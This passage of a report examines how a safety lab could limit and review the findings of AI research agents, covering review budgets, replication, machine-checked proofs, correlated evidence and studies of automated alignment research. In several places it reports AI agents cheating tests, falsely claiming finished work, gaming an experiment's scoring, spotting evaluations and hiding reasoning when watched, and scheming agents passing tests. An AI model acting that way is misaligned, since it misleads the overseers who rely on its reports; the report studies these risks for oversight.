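The team can also return findings to the agents for more work, which uses computing rather than reviewers' time. For example, agents can merge findings that answer the same question. Suppose 40 findings each report a test of the same training method on a different chatbot. Reviewing them separately would take 200 hours, but reviewing a single finding with all 40 results might take 8, because the reviewer would check the shared code once and rerun a few cases. The merged finding is one claim with more evidence, unlike a bundle of unrelated claims. An agent could leave out the chatbots on which the method failed, so the merged finding should list every original finding, and a program should check that none is missing.

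Agents can rank their findings too. The ranking should be based on how much depends on the answer, for instance whether anyone plans to use the method this month, rather than on effect size, which would put flukes near the top.

Replication removes flukes but not every kind of error. Suppose that 12 of the 20 wrong findings in a week are flukes and 8 rest on a faulty measure of deception. Agents repeat all 200 experiments on fresh data. Flukes pass this test 5% of the time, and correct findings pass 90% of the time. About 171 findings survive, of which about 9 are wrong. The share of wrong findings has fallen from 10% to 5%, but there are still 14 times as many findings as reviewers can check. All 8 findings based on the faulty measure survive, and they now look more reliable because they have been replicated.

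### Making the sender check first

Since October 2025, arXiv has required survey articles and position papers in computer science to pass peer review at a journal or conference before submission, according to *Attention Authors* (2025). Survey articles summarize existing research, and position papers argue for an opinion. Authors have to include proof of the review, and arXiv will probably reject papers without it. 404 Media reports that arXiv was receiving hundreds of survey articles a month and considered many of them "little more than annotated bibliographies". arXiv had never officially accepted either type of paper, but moderators used to make exceptions for good ones.

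The rule covers work that language models can produce easily because it needs no new results, and it doesn't apply to ordinary research papers. It can't have reduced total submissions much, because hundreds of surveys a month would have been at most about 5% of the roughly 20,000 papers arXiv was already receiving each month in 2024.

According to The Decoder, the rule relies on outside peer review because arXiv lacks the resources to do thorough checks itself. This shifts the checking to journals and conferences, which also have too few reviewers. A laboratory has to find its checkers internally. In the earlier example, if the 30 people who run agents each spent two hours a week checking their agents' findings before submission, they would add 60 hours of checking a week, as much as the safety team's entire review capacity. Their checks can filter out careless work but cannot replace independent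 review, because these people want their findings accepted.

arXiv's one-year ban punishes authors who haven't checked their AI tools' output. Besides nonexistent references, the evidence can be a chatbot's offer to revise its summary, or a table with a note telling the author to fill in the real numbers. A moderator flags the paper, the chair of the subject section confirms the evidence, and the author can appeal, according to ETV Bharat (2026).

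Early reports said that after a ban, authors would need peer review for everything they submitted to arXiv. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, later told CERN Courier (2026) that arXiv asks for peer-reviewed work only in some cases, and typically lifts the restriction after three such papers. When a member of a large collaboration posts a bad paper without clearance, arXiv lets the collaboration identify and discipline the person responsible instead of suspending thousands of co-authors.

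Reese Richardson is one of the integrity researchers who doubt that arXiv can enforce the ban. Richardson told Times Higher Education that, by one estimate, thousands of manuscripts a year may contain invented references, and that staff would have to judge each case and answer the appeals. If there were 3,000 cases a year and each took two hours, staff would spend 6,000 hours on them. Richardson adds that if arXiv punishes only a few offenders, the rest have little reason to change.

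His second point is less convincing for prolific authors. Someone who uses the full monthly allowance would lose 24 submissions in a year's ban, so even with a 5% chance of punishment they would lose 1.2 submissions on average, which probably outweighs the trouble of checking a reference list. The ban would deter someone who posts one paper a year much less.

More fundamentally, the ban catches only people who did not read their own papers. The Next Web points out that it misses fluent papers with wrong claims or fabricated data. arXiv uses a detection algorithm to find suspect papers, but Sigurðsson says such tools are useful only briefly because AI improves and authors adapt.

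A laboratory is better able to enforce such a rule because it has its agents' code and logs. A program can check that a finding's cited papers exist and that its numbers match the results files, and return the finding if either check fails. If a person keeps submitting findings that fail, the laboratory can suspend all of that person's submissions, not just those from one agent.

### What a machine can check

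Some findings need much less human time because a program can do most of the checking. Naito accepts that the argument for limiting submissions would weaken if machines could verify a growing share of output.

The proof checker Lean verifies that a formal proof is valid for the theorem exactly as written in code. A person still has to decide whether the theorem matches the agent's claim. Suppose an agent reports a proof that a monitor blocks every dangerous command, but the code defines "dangerous" as "on this list of 500 commands". The proof would be correct, but the monitor could still let through a dangerous command that was not on the list. If the list were empty by mistake, the theorem would be true of any monitor, including one that blocked nothing.

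Conventions can also mislead. Lean's standard mathematical library defines any number divided by zero as zero, so a theorem about error rates can hold for a monitor nobody has tested, because zero errors in zero trials counts as an error rate of zero. Finally, Lean lets authors add assumptions without proof or mark a gap with a placeholder. A program can list these, but a person has to judge whether the added assumptions are reasonable.

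The reviewer therefore reads the theorem, its definitions and its assumptions, but can skip the proof, which may be hundreds of times longer. If 20 of the week's 200 findings are formal proofs and each takes an hour to review, the team uses 20 hours on them and has 40 left for eight ordinary findings. It completes 28 reviews instead of 12. The saving disappears if the reviewer also needs to understand why the theorem is true, because the written explanation then has to match the code. It did not match in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem.

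Machines can check only part of an experimental finding. They can rerun the code, compare the numbers and search the training data for test questions, but they can't establish that a test meant to measure deception does so.

### AI sorting and summaries

An AI reviewer can read the 188 findings that nobody on the team has time to check. Suppose 10 of the week's 200 findings are important. If the team picks 12 at random, it will find 0.6 important ones on average. If the AI reviewer ranks the findings and places six of the important ones in its top 12, the team will find ten times as many by reviewing those 12. But the team will not notice the four it missed unless someone also reads a few findings from the bottom of the ranking.

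Summaries are riskier, because a person may rely on one instead of reading the finding. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, estimates that 10,000 agents each producing 1,000 tokens a second (a token is a word or part of one) would produce nearly a trillion tokens a day. A thousand people reading full time would get through about 100 million words a day, so summaries would have to be about 10,000 times shorter than the original. If computing power keeps growing at its recent rate, that ratio would reach a million within four years. People would then depend almost entirely on the AI system that writes the summaries. Lermen doubts that anyone can guarantee that such a system is trustworthy, because building a trustworthy one is itself an unsolved problem in AI safety.

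The estimate covers everything agents write while they work, including their reasoning, and assumes that they never pause for long. Reviewers of findings have a smaller load, about 17 times their capacity in the running example. They don't normally need to see an agent's discarded ideas. But if an agent ran an experiment 50 times and reported only the best run, the finding may contain no trace of the other 49. A reviewer would have to search the logs or rely on an AI system that had searched them.

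Even a summary of a short document can mislead. Naito cites a study of clinical notes in which AI summaries contained invented statements in 1.47% of cases and omissions in 3.45%. If the same rates applied to 188 summaries a week, about three would contain an invented statement and six or seven an omission. Naito adds that a summary can reverse the meaning of its source even when every statement in it comes from that source. For example, a summary could say "the method halves deception" but leave out the explanation, given later in the finding, that the model had started declining half of all questions.

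People also check less once the first few summaries turn out to be accurate, as Lermen warns. AI systems should therefore decide only the order in which people read findings, not approve or reject them. Each statement in a summary should link to the evidence for it, and reviewers should compare a few randomly chosen summaries with the full findings every week. Using a different model for sorting than for the agents also helps, because a model may miss its own kinds of mistake.

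### Reviewing a random sample

A random sample gives an undistorted picture of the findings left out of review, unlike any selection made by a person or an AI system. If 10% of findings are flawed, reviewers who check 12 at random have a 72% chance (1 − 0.9¹²) of detecting at least one flawed finding, assuming they recognize every flaw. If they catch 80% of flaws, as careful reviewers in the running example do, the chance falls to 63%.

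A sample of 12 is too small to show that a week's findings are sound. Even if reviewers miss nothing and find no flaws in the sample, up to 22% of the week's findings could be flawed, at the 95% confidence level. Over 13 weeks, though, the team would check 156 findings. If 16 were flawed, it could estimate the share of flawed findings at about 10%, give or take five percentage points. The team could use this estimate to judge whether its agents are improving and how much risk its colleagues take when they use unreviewed work.

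Reviewers learn little about any single unreviewed finding by checking a sample. If 10% of findings are flawed, an unchecked one has about a 10% chance of being wrong, regardless of whether the 12 they checked were sound. A team would mislead its colleagues by telling them the week's findings had "passed sampling".

Random selection is hard to manipulate, because a sender cannot improve a finding's chances by making it look more exciting. But if the team used all 12 weekly reviews for the random sample, most would go to findings nobody plans to use. The team could instead reserve three reviews a week, or 39 a quarter, for the sample and use the other nine for the most important findings. The margin of error in the quarterly estimate would then grow to about nine points.

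### Admitting extra findings at a cost

A team with no slots left may still have a finding it badly wants reviewed. Naito proposes an extra route for submissions that exceed their sender's allowance or have too high a workload score. As described earlier, this score compares a submission's countable features with the medians for past submissions.

Naito would take the medians from a fixed period, preferably before generative AI became common. If the medians kept changing, all submissions could grow longer without anyone's score rising. The weight of each feature should come from the institution's own records of how long reviews took. The institution should add the features instead of multiplying them if adding predicts those times better.

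A submission whose score *S* is no higher than a threshold *S*₀, from a sender who still has allowance left, enters review directly. Any other submission pays a cost multiplied by *k* = max(1, *S*/*S*₀). With a threshold of 2, a finding that scores 8 would pay four times the basic cost. Naito sets four requirements for this route:

1. It must not judge whether a submission is correct or good. An automated judge can make mistakes and senders can learn to satisfy it, while a human judge would use up the time that the route is supposed to protect.
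2. It must not take more of the reviewers' time as more submissions use it.
3. An identified person must pay the cost in their own time. Otherwise senders could use borrowed accounts or simply buy their way in.
4. Each submission must pay separately, because a pass that covered many submissions would make the next one free again.

Naito gives waiting in person as an example of a route that meets all four. The sender shows identification at an office, waits, shows it again and receives a code that admits one submission. If the basic wait were two hours, the finding above would require eight. An AI system can write 100,000 drafts for very little money, but admitting them all would take 100,000 separate waits.

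The argument for making senders wait rather than pay is that some have thousands of times more money than others, while everyone has the same number of hours in a day. A fee that made a rich company hesitate would shut out most individuals. In a laboratory, computing budget would take the place of money, and a team with ten times the budget could get ten times as many reviews. Rich senders can still pay people to wait for them, but the number of people they hire then limits how much they can submit.

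Waiting does not deter senders when a submission is worth a lot to them. In Naito's example, with *k* = 2, deterring a sender whose time costs 30 an hour from making a submission worth 10,000 to them would take a basic wait of more than 166 hours. Waiting is also harder on people who have disabilities or live far from an office. Naito offers waiting only as proof that a route can meet the four requirements, and recommends that institutions start with limits on submissions and a cap on review hours.

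A laboratory's researchers could earn room for extra findings by reviewing, which would be less wasteful than making them sit idle. A person who wanted an extra finding admitted would first spend five hours checking one from another team, which would free the five hours that reviewers need for the extra finding. This would work only if the person knew enough to review properly. Somebody would also have to spot-check these reviews, so the arrangement would meet the second requirement only approximately. If researchers earn extra findings in any other way, those findings have to fit within the 12 reviews a week.

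### Choosing a route and labeling the rest

The following table suggests a route for each type of finding.

| Type of finding | Route | What a person still does |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that a safeguard in use does not work | Review ahead of everything else | Full review |
| Result that would change a safeguard or a training run | Wait for a review slot; no use until then | Full review |
| Formal proof | Machine check | Reads the theorem, definitions and assumptions |
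| Several answers to one question | Return to the agents to merge | Reviews the merged finding |
| Surprising result from a single experiment | Return to the agents to replicate | Reviews it if it survives |
| Survey or interpretation of other findings | Sender checks first | A named person confirms having read it and its sources |
| Urgent finding from a team with no slots left | Extra route | Sender reviews another team's finding |
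| Everything else | Holding list with an expiry date | Reviews a random sample |

Most findings will end up in the last row, and colleagues will be able to read them. The laboratory should therefore label every finding "unreviewed" as soon as an agent files it, and only a reviewer should be able to remove the label. If a program has checked part of a finding, the label should show which part, such as "proof checked, theorem not read". The label should never indicate that other findings in the same batch passed review.

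The label also has to carry over to later work. A reviewed finding that relies on an unreviewed one should be marked "depends on unreviewed work" until somebody reviews the earlier finding. Nobody should change a safeguard or start a training run based on a finding with either label unless a named person approves the exception in writing.

Both agents and people will read these findings, so the label should be part of the text that an agent retrieves, not just a colored tag on a web page. Reports should link to the original finding instead of copying it, so that readers see its current status.

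## What can go wrong when findings are used unreviewed

Some colleagues will ignore an "unreviewed" label when they face a deadline. In the running example, 20 of the 200 findings that agents produce each week are flawed, and careful reviewers catch 80% of the flaws in what they read. If the safety team picks 12 findings at random for review, 1.2 of them will be flawed on average, and reviewers will catch 0.96 of those. Colleagues who use everything that reviewers have not rejected will then use about 19 flawed findings a week, compared with 0.24 a week, or roughly one a month, if they use only what reviewers have approved.

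The limit reduces the number of flawed findings used each week nearly eightyfold, mostly because only 11 findings are used instead of 199. Reviewing accounts for only a small part of the reduction, by lowering the flawed share of the findings in use from 9.6% to 2.2%, a factor of about four. The limit also keeps about 169 sound findings out of use every week, so the case for it depends on how much damage a flawed finding can do.

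### How safety research can mislead without sabotage

A flawed finding does the most damage when it helps persuade a developer that a dangerous AI system is safe. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue that this could happen even if no agent intended harm. They examine a plan to have AI agents do alignment research, meaning research on how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Each generation of agents would study the next, and people would hand over more of the work as the agents improved. Bowkis and colleagues assume that no agent is scheming, or covertly pursuing a goal of its own.

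The plan has to end in an "overall safety assessment", an estimate of the probability that the next system is not scheming. The developer deploys the system if the estimated risk is low enough. The estimate therefore has to be calibrated, meaning that if a developer gave each of a hundred systems a 1% risk of scheming, about one of them should turn out to scheme.

Producing this estimate requires tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically wrong. One is interpreting measurements. Nobody can safely put a powerful system in a position to cause a disaster and watch what it does, so researchers rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models. They then have to judge how well a good score on an honesty test predicts the system's behavior after deployment. Another task is combining many uncertain results into one probability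 when the same mistake could affect several of them.

If people judge these tasks badly, agents trained on their judgments will repeat the mistakes, and reviewers with the same blind spots will approve the results. Some findings will be wrong, and the assessment will incorrectly combine others that are right within their stated uncertainty. In both cases the developer becomes confident in a system that may be dangerous.

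Scientists often make mistakes of this kind, and later work usually corrects them. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light traveled through an invisible medium called the aether. They abandoned the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. That delay put nobody in danger, but a developer with a wrong safety assessment may deploy the system before anyone finds the mistake.

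The argument is weaker if people can reliably judge most safety research. Joe Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research* that much empirical alignment research looks like normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. Bowkis and colleagues in effect reply that even routine-looking experiments involve many judgment calls. An agent testing a model for bad behavior, for example, must decide which behaviors to look for, how to set up the situation and how to interpret the response.

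Bowkis and colleagues want developers to find ways of training agents to do the hard tasks reliably, and they describe the leading approaches as unsolved. They don't propose limiting agents' output to what reviewers can check, but doing so is a way to keep some of the flawed findings out of safety decisions in the meantime.

### Why reviewers may miss errors by AI agents

Reviewers miss some of the errors human researchers make, but Bowkis and colleagues expect agents' errors to be harder to catch, partly because developers train agents on human approval. Agents learn to avoid the errors people notice, which leaves the ones they overlook.

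Suppose training removed every flaw that the safety team's careful reviewers can detect. Agents would then produce 4 flawed findings a week instead of 20, which would help anyone using unreviewed work. But reviewers would catch none of the four. The 12 findings reviewed each week would still include an average of 0.24 flawed ones, as before, and the review records would look the same as those of a team whose agents never made mistakes. The effect could be worse if training taught agents to hide flaws instead of avoiding them.

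Current models already misreport their work under pressure. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' reports on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. These tasks are extreme, and Bowkis and colleagues say many such errors are still relatively easy to catch.

Agents may also make mistakes that no human researcher would make. In one of the paper's examples, an agent writes a test of whether a model schemes and names the file "scheming_test.py". The model could see the name and behave well because of it. A reviewer who checked the statistics and the code might never think about the file name.

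Future agents may base their safety arguments on concepts that people cannot follow at all. The mathematician who found one of OpenAI's papers unintelligible had a milder version of this problem, since a clearer explanation might have helped him. The prediction about future agents concerns much more capable systems, and the rest of the argument does not depend on it.

A large number of findings makes these problems worse, because reviewers who feel pressure to read quickly miss more errors. Limiting the agents' output relieves that pressure, but it helps much less with errors that a careful reviewer would miss even with plenty of time.

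### Ten studies that share one flaw

Agents built on the same model share its training and therefore many of its mistakes. Their findings may also rely on the same methods and assumptions, and the people who review those findings may share biases. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next system is not scheming, but all assume the same theory of how AI agents behave. If that theory is wrong, all ten papers may be wrong.

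Suppose a developer considers a new system equally likely to be safe or unsafe and commissions ten studies, all of which clear it. Each study always clears a safe system and has a 20% chance of mistakenly clearing an unsafe one. If the studies' errors are independent, the chance that all ten would clear an unsafe system is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. The probability that the system is unsafe after these results is then also about one in ten million.

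Now suppose that all ten studies use the same test for deception, and there is a 10% chance that the test is faulty and clears every system. To keep each study's error rate at 20%, assume that studies using a sound test mistakenly clear an unsafe system one time in nine. The chance that all ten clear an unsafe system is 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)¹⁰, or almost exactly 0.1. If all ten clear a system, the probability that it is unsafe is therefore 0.1/1.1, or about 9%.

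Each study is equally reliable in both cases, so nobody could detect the difference from individual studies' error rates. A developer who wrongly treated the ten as independent would underestimate the risk by a factor of almost 900,000. Adding a thousand more studies that use the same test would leave the risk at 9%.

Checking the test would help much more. If a reviewer who detects 80% of faults finds none in the test, the chance that the test is faulty falls from 10% to 2.2%, and the chance that the system is unsafe falls to about 2.1%. A team with only 12 reviews a week should therefore use some of them to check the tests and datasets that many findings rely on.

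Automated research has already produced papers that share an error. *ScientistOne* (2026) describes a system that came with a hand-made list of important papers. One entry gave a real paper the wrong title, and the system cited this nonexistent title in all three papers it wrote on one topic. This error was harmless, but a faulty dataset could spread in the same way.

Limiting the output of AI research agents makes the evidence easier to combine, because a team can work out the connections among 12 findings more easily than among 200. But somebody has to choose the 12, and Bowkis and colleagues warn that if an agent selects the key papers, the team avoids the problem of combining the evidence only by trusting the agent's judgment about which papers matter.

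### How often AI-written research is wrong

The 10% in the running example is invented. Studies published in 2026 suggest that the true rate depends heavily on the agent and on what counts as a flaw.

Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *FARS*, describe an automated research system built by their company, Analemma. It wrote 166 papers on AI in 417 hours, at a cost of about $1,120 each. Volunteers then reviewed 140 of them over about three weeks. The reviewers had access to the code, logs and raw results, and reported integrity problems, such as fabricated results or nonexistent citations, in 39 (28%). Only 16 papers reached the score that would normally mean acceptance at a major conference, and 14 of those had just one reviewer.

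The reviewers also seem to have missed problems. They raised 47 flags about the 39 papers, or 1.2 per paper, although reviewed papers had two reviewers on average. Unless most of the faulty papers had only one reviewer, one reviewer often reported a problem that another overlooked or considered too minor to flag.

In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three commercial coding agents write 39 computer science papers each, then compared every paper with its code and results.

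| Agent and model | Paper contradicts its code or results | False or incorrect references | Experiments too limited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 5% | 8% | 41% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | 31% | 36% | 26% |
| Kimi Code with K2.5 | 77% | 72% | 82% |

Codex rarely misreported its results, but many of its papers were pilot studies too small to establish much. None of the 117 papers met the standard of a leading conference. Newer models may do better, but the variation between agents is a reason for a laboratory to measure its own agents' error rate rather than rely on a published figure.

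*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites a test designed to tempt agents into misconduct, in which 34.2% of 231 runs failed or produced flawed work. Ordinary research presents such temptations less often, so this figure is a poor guide to everyday error rates.

These studies mostly count faults that a reviewer can find by comparing a paper with its files. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can do sound research on difficult questions. The agents were given the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions, so that they could not look up the answers. One submission was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data a model receives no longer resemble the data it was built for. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 of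 model use and additional computing for experiments. An author of each original paper graded the result.

The agents did all the engineering, including repairing faulty computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. The researchers fixed only one technical fault, in the software that ran the agents. Both authors nevertheless rejected the papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They objected to hand-picked or artificial data, conclusions that did not follow from the experiments, little original contribution, and writing that was hard to understand. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five.

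A paper can deserve rejection without being false. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to support a more attractive conclusion. But after a few ways of detecting changes in the data failed, the second agent concluded that no method based on the model's internal workings could succeed. Viet Nguyen, the author who graded the paper, called this "a huge leap". Even though every number in the paper was correct, a colleague who relied on that conclusion without review might abandon a promising line of research.

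Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents fail in this way. The graders also knew that an AI had written the work, and they had already answered the questions by their own methods. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some core team members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. The team repeated one of the two experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw similar failures, so the results are less likely to be specific to one model or its software. They plan to test newer models on more papers.

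### What reviewers can detect

A throttle improves the quality of the findings in use only if reviewers can recognize their flaws. If the reviewers in the running example catch 20% of flaws instead of 80%, about 8% of the findings they approve are flawed, compared with 10% of all findings. The throttle would then reduce the amount of research people use but hardly improve its quality.

Faults in AI-written research are much easier to detect with access to the underlying files. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) tested automated detection of four methodological faults, including reporting only the most favorable results. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* gives the accuracy in this test as 53.7% from the papers alone and 81.5% with the records of the work, where guessing would score about 50%. These figures also count correct verdicts on sound papers, so they are not directly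 comparable with the 80% of flaws that the example team catches.

*ScientistOne* reports a case in which a paper described a solver that used a language model to guide its search, but the submitted code followed a fixed procedure and never called a language model. Someone reading only the paper would miss this fault, which a reviewer with the code could discover in minutes.

AI reviewers can find some of these faults. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from Nature journals, and some credited AI reviewers with finding problems in code that human reviewers had missed. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents could send drafts to a separate AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper. It raised many of the same criticisms as the human experts and never recommended acceptance. But both papers were bad, so the experiment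 could not show whether it would have approved a good one. The reviewer also listed serious faults among many minor ones, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. A more lenient outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave that recommendation too much weight.

AI reviewers can be easy to fool. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* cites a study in which they accepted up to 82% of fabricated papers, depending on the set-up. Zhang and colleagues found that an AI reviewer that read only the paper scored Claude Code's work about as high as the average human submission to ICLR, a leading AI conference. But this reviewer barely distinguished papers the conference had accepted from those it had rejected, so its scores are weak evidence of quality. AI reviewers that could also inspect the accompanying files scored Claude Code's papers 0.85 points lower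 on a ten-point scale.

If a test for deception measures something else, reviewers cannot tell from any record of the work, because the code runs and the numbers match even though the conclusion is wrong. Suppose the example team's reviewers would miss 4 of the week's 20 flawed findings, and all 4 depend on a test that everyone on the team trusts. A second reviewer from the team would approve all 4 too, whereas if reviewers' mistakes were independent, a second review would leave only 0.8 of them on average. The team therefore gains more from a reviewer who does not share its assumptions than from a second colleague who does. It can learn how much its reviewers miss only by testing them, for instance with planted errors.

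### Whether people would believe unreviewed findings

One reader of the paper by Bowkis and colleagues, who works on verifying physical machines such as robots, thinks part of the problem is easier than the paper suggests. Engineers can list the situations in which a system must behave well and measure how many of them the tests cover. This lets them replace part of a vague judgment with a count. It doesn't establish that the tests measure the right thing, and the reader concedes that it doesn't help with combining correlated evidence.

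Another reader thinks the problem is harder. Before 2008, banks priced bundles of home loans using correlations from a period when house prices had only risen. Each calculation was correct, but the total was disastrously wrong. In this reader's view, better ways of combining the evidence would not have helped, because nobody inside the system had a reason to question the assumption behind all of it. Similarly, even if output is limited to 12 findings a week and a team reviews each one perfectly, the team could still reach a badly wrong conclusion if it never questions the assumptions the findings share.

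A different objection is that people would not believe unreviewed findings. They would know that some AI-written research is wrong but not which, so they would give all of it less weight. A million AI-written papers might then change their minds only as much as a few thousand written by people would. Most of the harm would be wasted effort rather than false confidence, though people might still believe findings that agreed with what they already thought.

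The objection is sound if people discount the evidence as a whole rather than just each finding separately. In the calculation above, a study with a 20% chance of clearing an unsafe system multiplies the odds that the system is safe by five. A cautious developer might count each study as only doubling the odds, and after ten studies would still put them at 1,024 to 1. If the studies share a test, the correct figure is about 10 to 1.

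Nobody appears to have measured how people discount AI-written research when they read large amounts of it. If they discount it heavily enough, unreviewed findings are less dangerous than Bowkis and colleagues fear, but a laboratory also loses less by not using them.

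## What slowing safety research costs, and when it is worth it

In the running example, letting people use only reviewed findings keeps about 169 sound findings a week out of use. That might be acceptable if all other AI research were delayed too. But AI agents also do capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems more powerful, so a safety team that waits for its reviewers may fall behind the systems it is trying to make safe.

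### What happens if only safety research waits

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes this danger in *Can we safely automate alignment research*. In one feedback loop, capable AI systems help build more capable ones. In another, people use AI systems they can trust to get better at handling the next ones safely. If the first loop speeds up sharply while safety work still depends on what Carlsmith calls "slow, scarce humans", those people will run out of time unless making the new systems safe takes very little work. The developer then has to hold capabilities back, hand much of the safety research to AI, or build systems it doesn't know how to control.

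In a hypothetical case, the example team needs 300 reviewed findings before it can judge whether the laboratory's next model is safe. At 12 reviews a week, this takes 25 weeks. If building the model also takes 25 weeks, the team finishes on time. If AI help doubles the speed of capabilities research, the model is ready after 12.5 weeks, when the team has reviewed 150 findings. At ten times the speed, the model is ready after 2.5 weeks, when the team has reviewed 30.

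Carlsmith thinks restraining AI capabilities is extremely important, but he worries that a large amount of restraint, such as a sustained global pause, will be hard to achieve. He therefore wants developers to aim for AI systems that can safely do alignment research at least as well as top human experts. Building such a system should be no harder than directly building a safe superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people), and the system could then help with the rest of the problem. A strict limit on output makes this plan less useful, because however quickly the AI systems worked, the laboratory could use their results only as fast as people read them.

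Much of Carlsmith's essay concerns how people could evaluate what AI research agents produce, and he lists failure to do so among the main ways the plan could go wrong. But he doesn't think the research always has to wait for people. They could let automated research continue, evaluate the work as it appears, and step in only when they find a problem. A team that did this would use findings by default and withdraw the bad ones later, which works only if the team can still undo the damage when it finds the error.

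### Checking the agent instead of each finding

Carlsmith also separates evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. A hospital can judge a surgeon by the result of every operation, or by the surgeon's training, exams and record. Most evaluation mixes the two, and Carlsmith expects the same for AI research. A laboratory could evaluate an agent's process by giving the agent questions with known answers, checking whether it reports its failed runs, and studying its internal workings. The laboratory would then predict how the agent will behave on questions whose answers nobody can check directly.

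Review time grows with the number of findings, while testing time grows with the number of agent versions, which is much smaller. If the example team spent 100 hours testing a version that then produced 200 findings a week for 13 weeks, testing would take about 2.3 minutes per finding, compared with 5 hours for a full review.

The saving is worthwhile only if the agent behaves the same way on real work as it does in tests. Carlsmith thinks behavioral testing can be extremely powerful as long as the agent isn't scheming. A scheming agent could behave well whenever it suspects a test, or deliberately withhold good research. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, says safety testers found that around half the time, OpenAI's Astra model could tell it was being tested. The model also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it.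 Good test results from such a model are weak evidence of how it will behave on real work, so a team would still have to review some of its real findings.

How much people need to check also depends on the kind of research, and Carlsmith describes three. In "number-go-up" work, the main question is whether a clear measurement improved. In "normal science", people ask whether an experiment supports a hypothesis or whether the mathematics is correct, and they have a good record of answering such questions. In conceptual research, no experiment or proof can settle a dispute, so people can only think about the argument. Carlsmith, whose field is philosophy, considers humanity's record there much weaker. He would automate the empirical research first and use it to improve the methods for evaluating conceptual research.

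If he is right, a team that applies one limit to all safety research will slow some of the work that could make later checking easier. A rule that requires human review of all AI research, including capabilities research, would also slow safety research more than capabilities research. Suppose a reviewer needs half an hour to confirm that a change makes training faster, but five hours to confirm that it makes a model more honest. If each team has 60 hours of review a week, the capabilities team could approve 120 findings and the safety team 12.

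Carlsmith is somewhat reassured because companies also need to evaluate AI work in capabilities research, biology and other sciences, and will spend heavily on learning how. But mistakes in those fields may do less harm, and the solutions may arrive after safety researchers most need them.

### What automated safety research has achieved

Two experiments suggest what a laboratory could lose by holding its agents to human speed. In the first, the April 2026 study mentioned at the start of this report, agents closed 97% of a performance gap and human researchers closed 23%. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the task has a small, weak model teach a larger one, and the small model represents people who supervise AI systems smarter than themselves.

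The researchers refined four promising methods from earlier work, while nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 developed their own ideas and shared results on a forum. The 97% was for chat tasks. On tasks the agents had not seen, their best method closed 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding. Their second-best closed 75% in mathematics but made coding results worse. Anthropic also tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system and found no statistically significant improvement. That trial tested only one idea with a simple scoring method, so its design may explain the failure more than the agents' abilities do.

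The agents also tried to cheat. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it skipped the teacher and had the larger model give that answer. Another ran the code it was supposed to judge and read off the result. Anthropic caught and disqualified both, and concluded that people need to inspect the agents' methods as well as their results. Anthropic also suggests that the main bottleneck in alignment research could shift from coming up with ideas to evaluating experiments, which would make reviewers' time even more valuable.

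The August 2026 experiment, whose shared leaderboard an earlier section described, covered more problems. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* reports the experiment, and *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, describes it in detail. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten faults in small open models, including deception, flattery of the user's opinions, and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each fault, several benchmarks measured how far a new training method moved the model toward perfect behavior. The best methods reduced all ten faults, even on benchmarks the agents had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

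For comparison, 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety, given up to eight hours each, proposed 30 ideas covering seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, and the researchers received $150 an hour.

Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and picking the top score favors methods that scored well partly by luck. The strongest alignment researchers, with more time and resources, might also have done better. Still, the study gives little reason to make agents wait for people to choose a direction, because 30 runs that started from a human idea performed about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their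 own.

The methods may also have made the models worse in ways that the experiment was too small to detect. A method failed the capability check only if the trained model did clearly worse in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten of the reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. All of these methods passed, because the check had too few test questions to reliably detect drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

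In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct all ten faults in a slightly more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on a behavioral audit, compared with 72% for the released model. This is the stronger evidence that limiting agents' output could delay useful work, since the model being corrected was close to the frontier. But Sonnet 5 had optimized against the same audit, so the score may overstate how safe the model had become.

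How much a throttle would have slowed the research depended on where the laboratory applied it. If the example team had required a review of each of 150 methods before any agent could build on it, the reviews, at five hours each, would have taken 750 hours, or 12.5 weeks, for an experiment that lasted at most 48 hours. If the team had limited only which findings left the experiment, it would have lost almost nothing, because reviewers would have needed to see only the winning method and the benchmarks.

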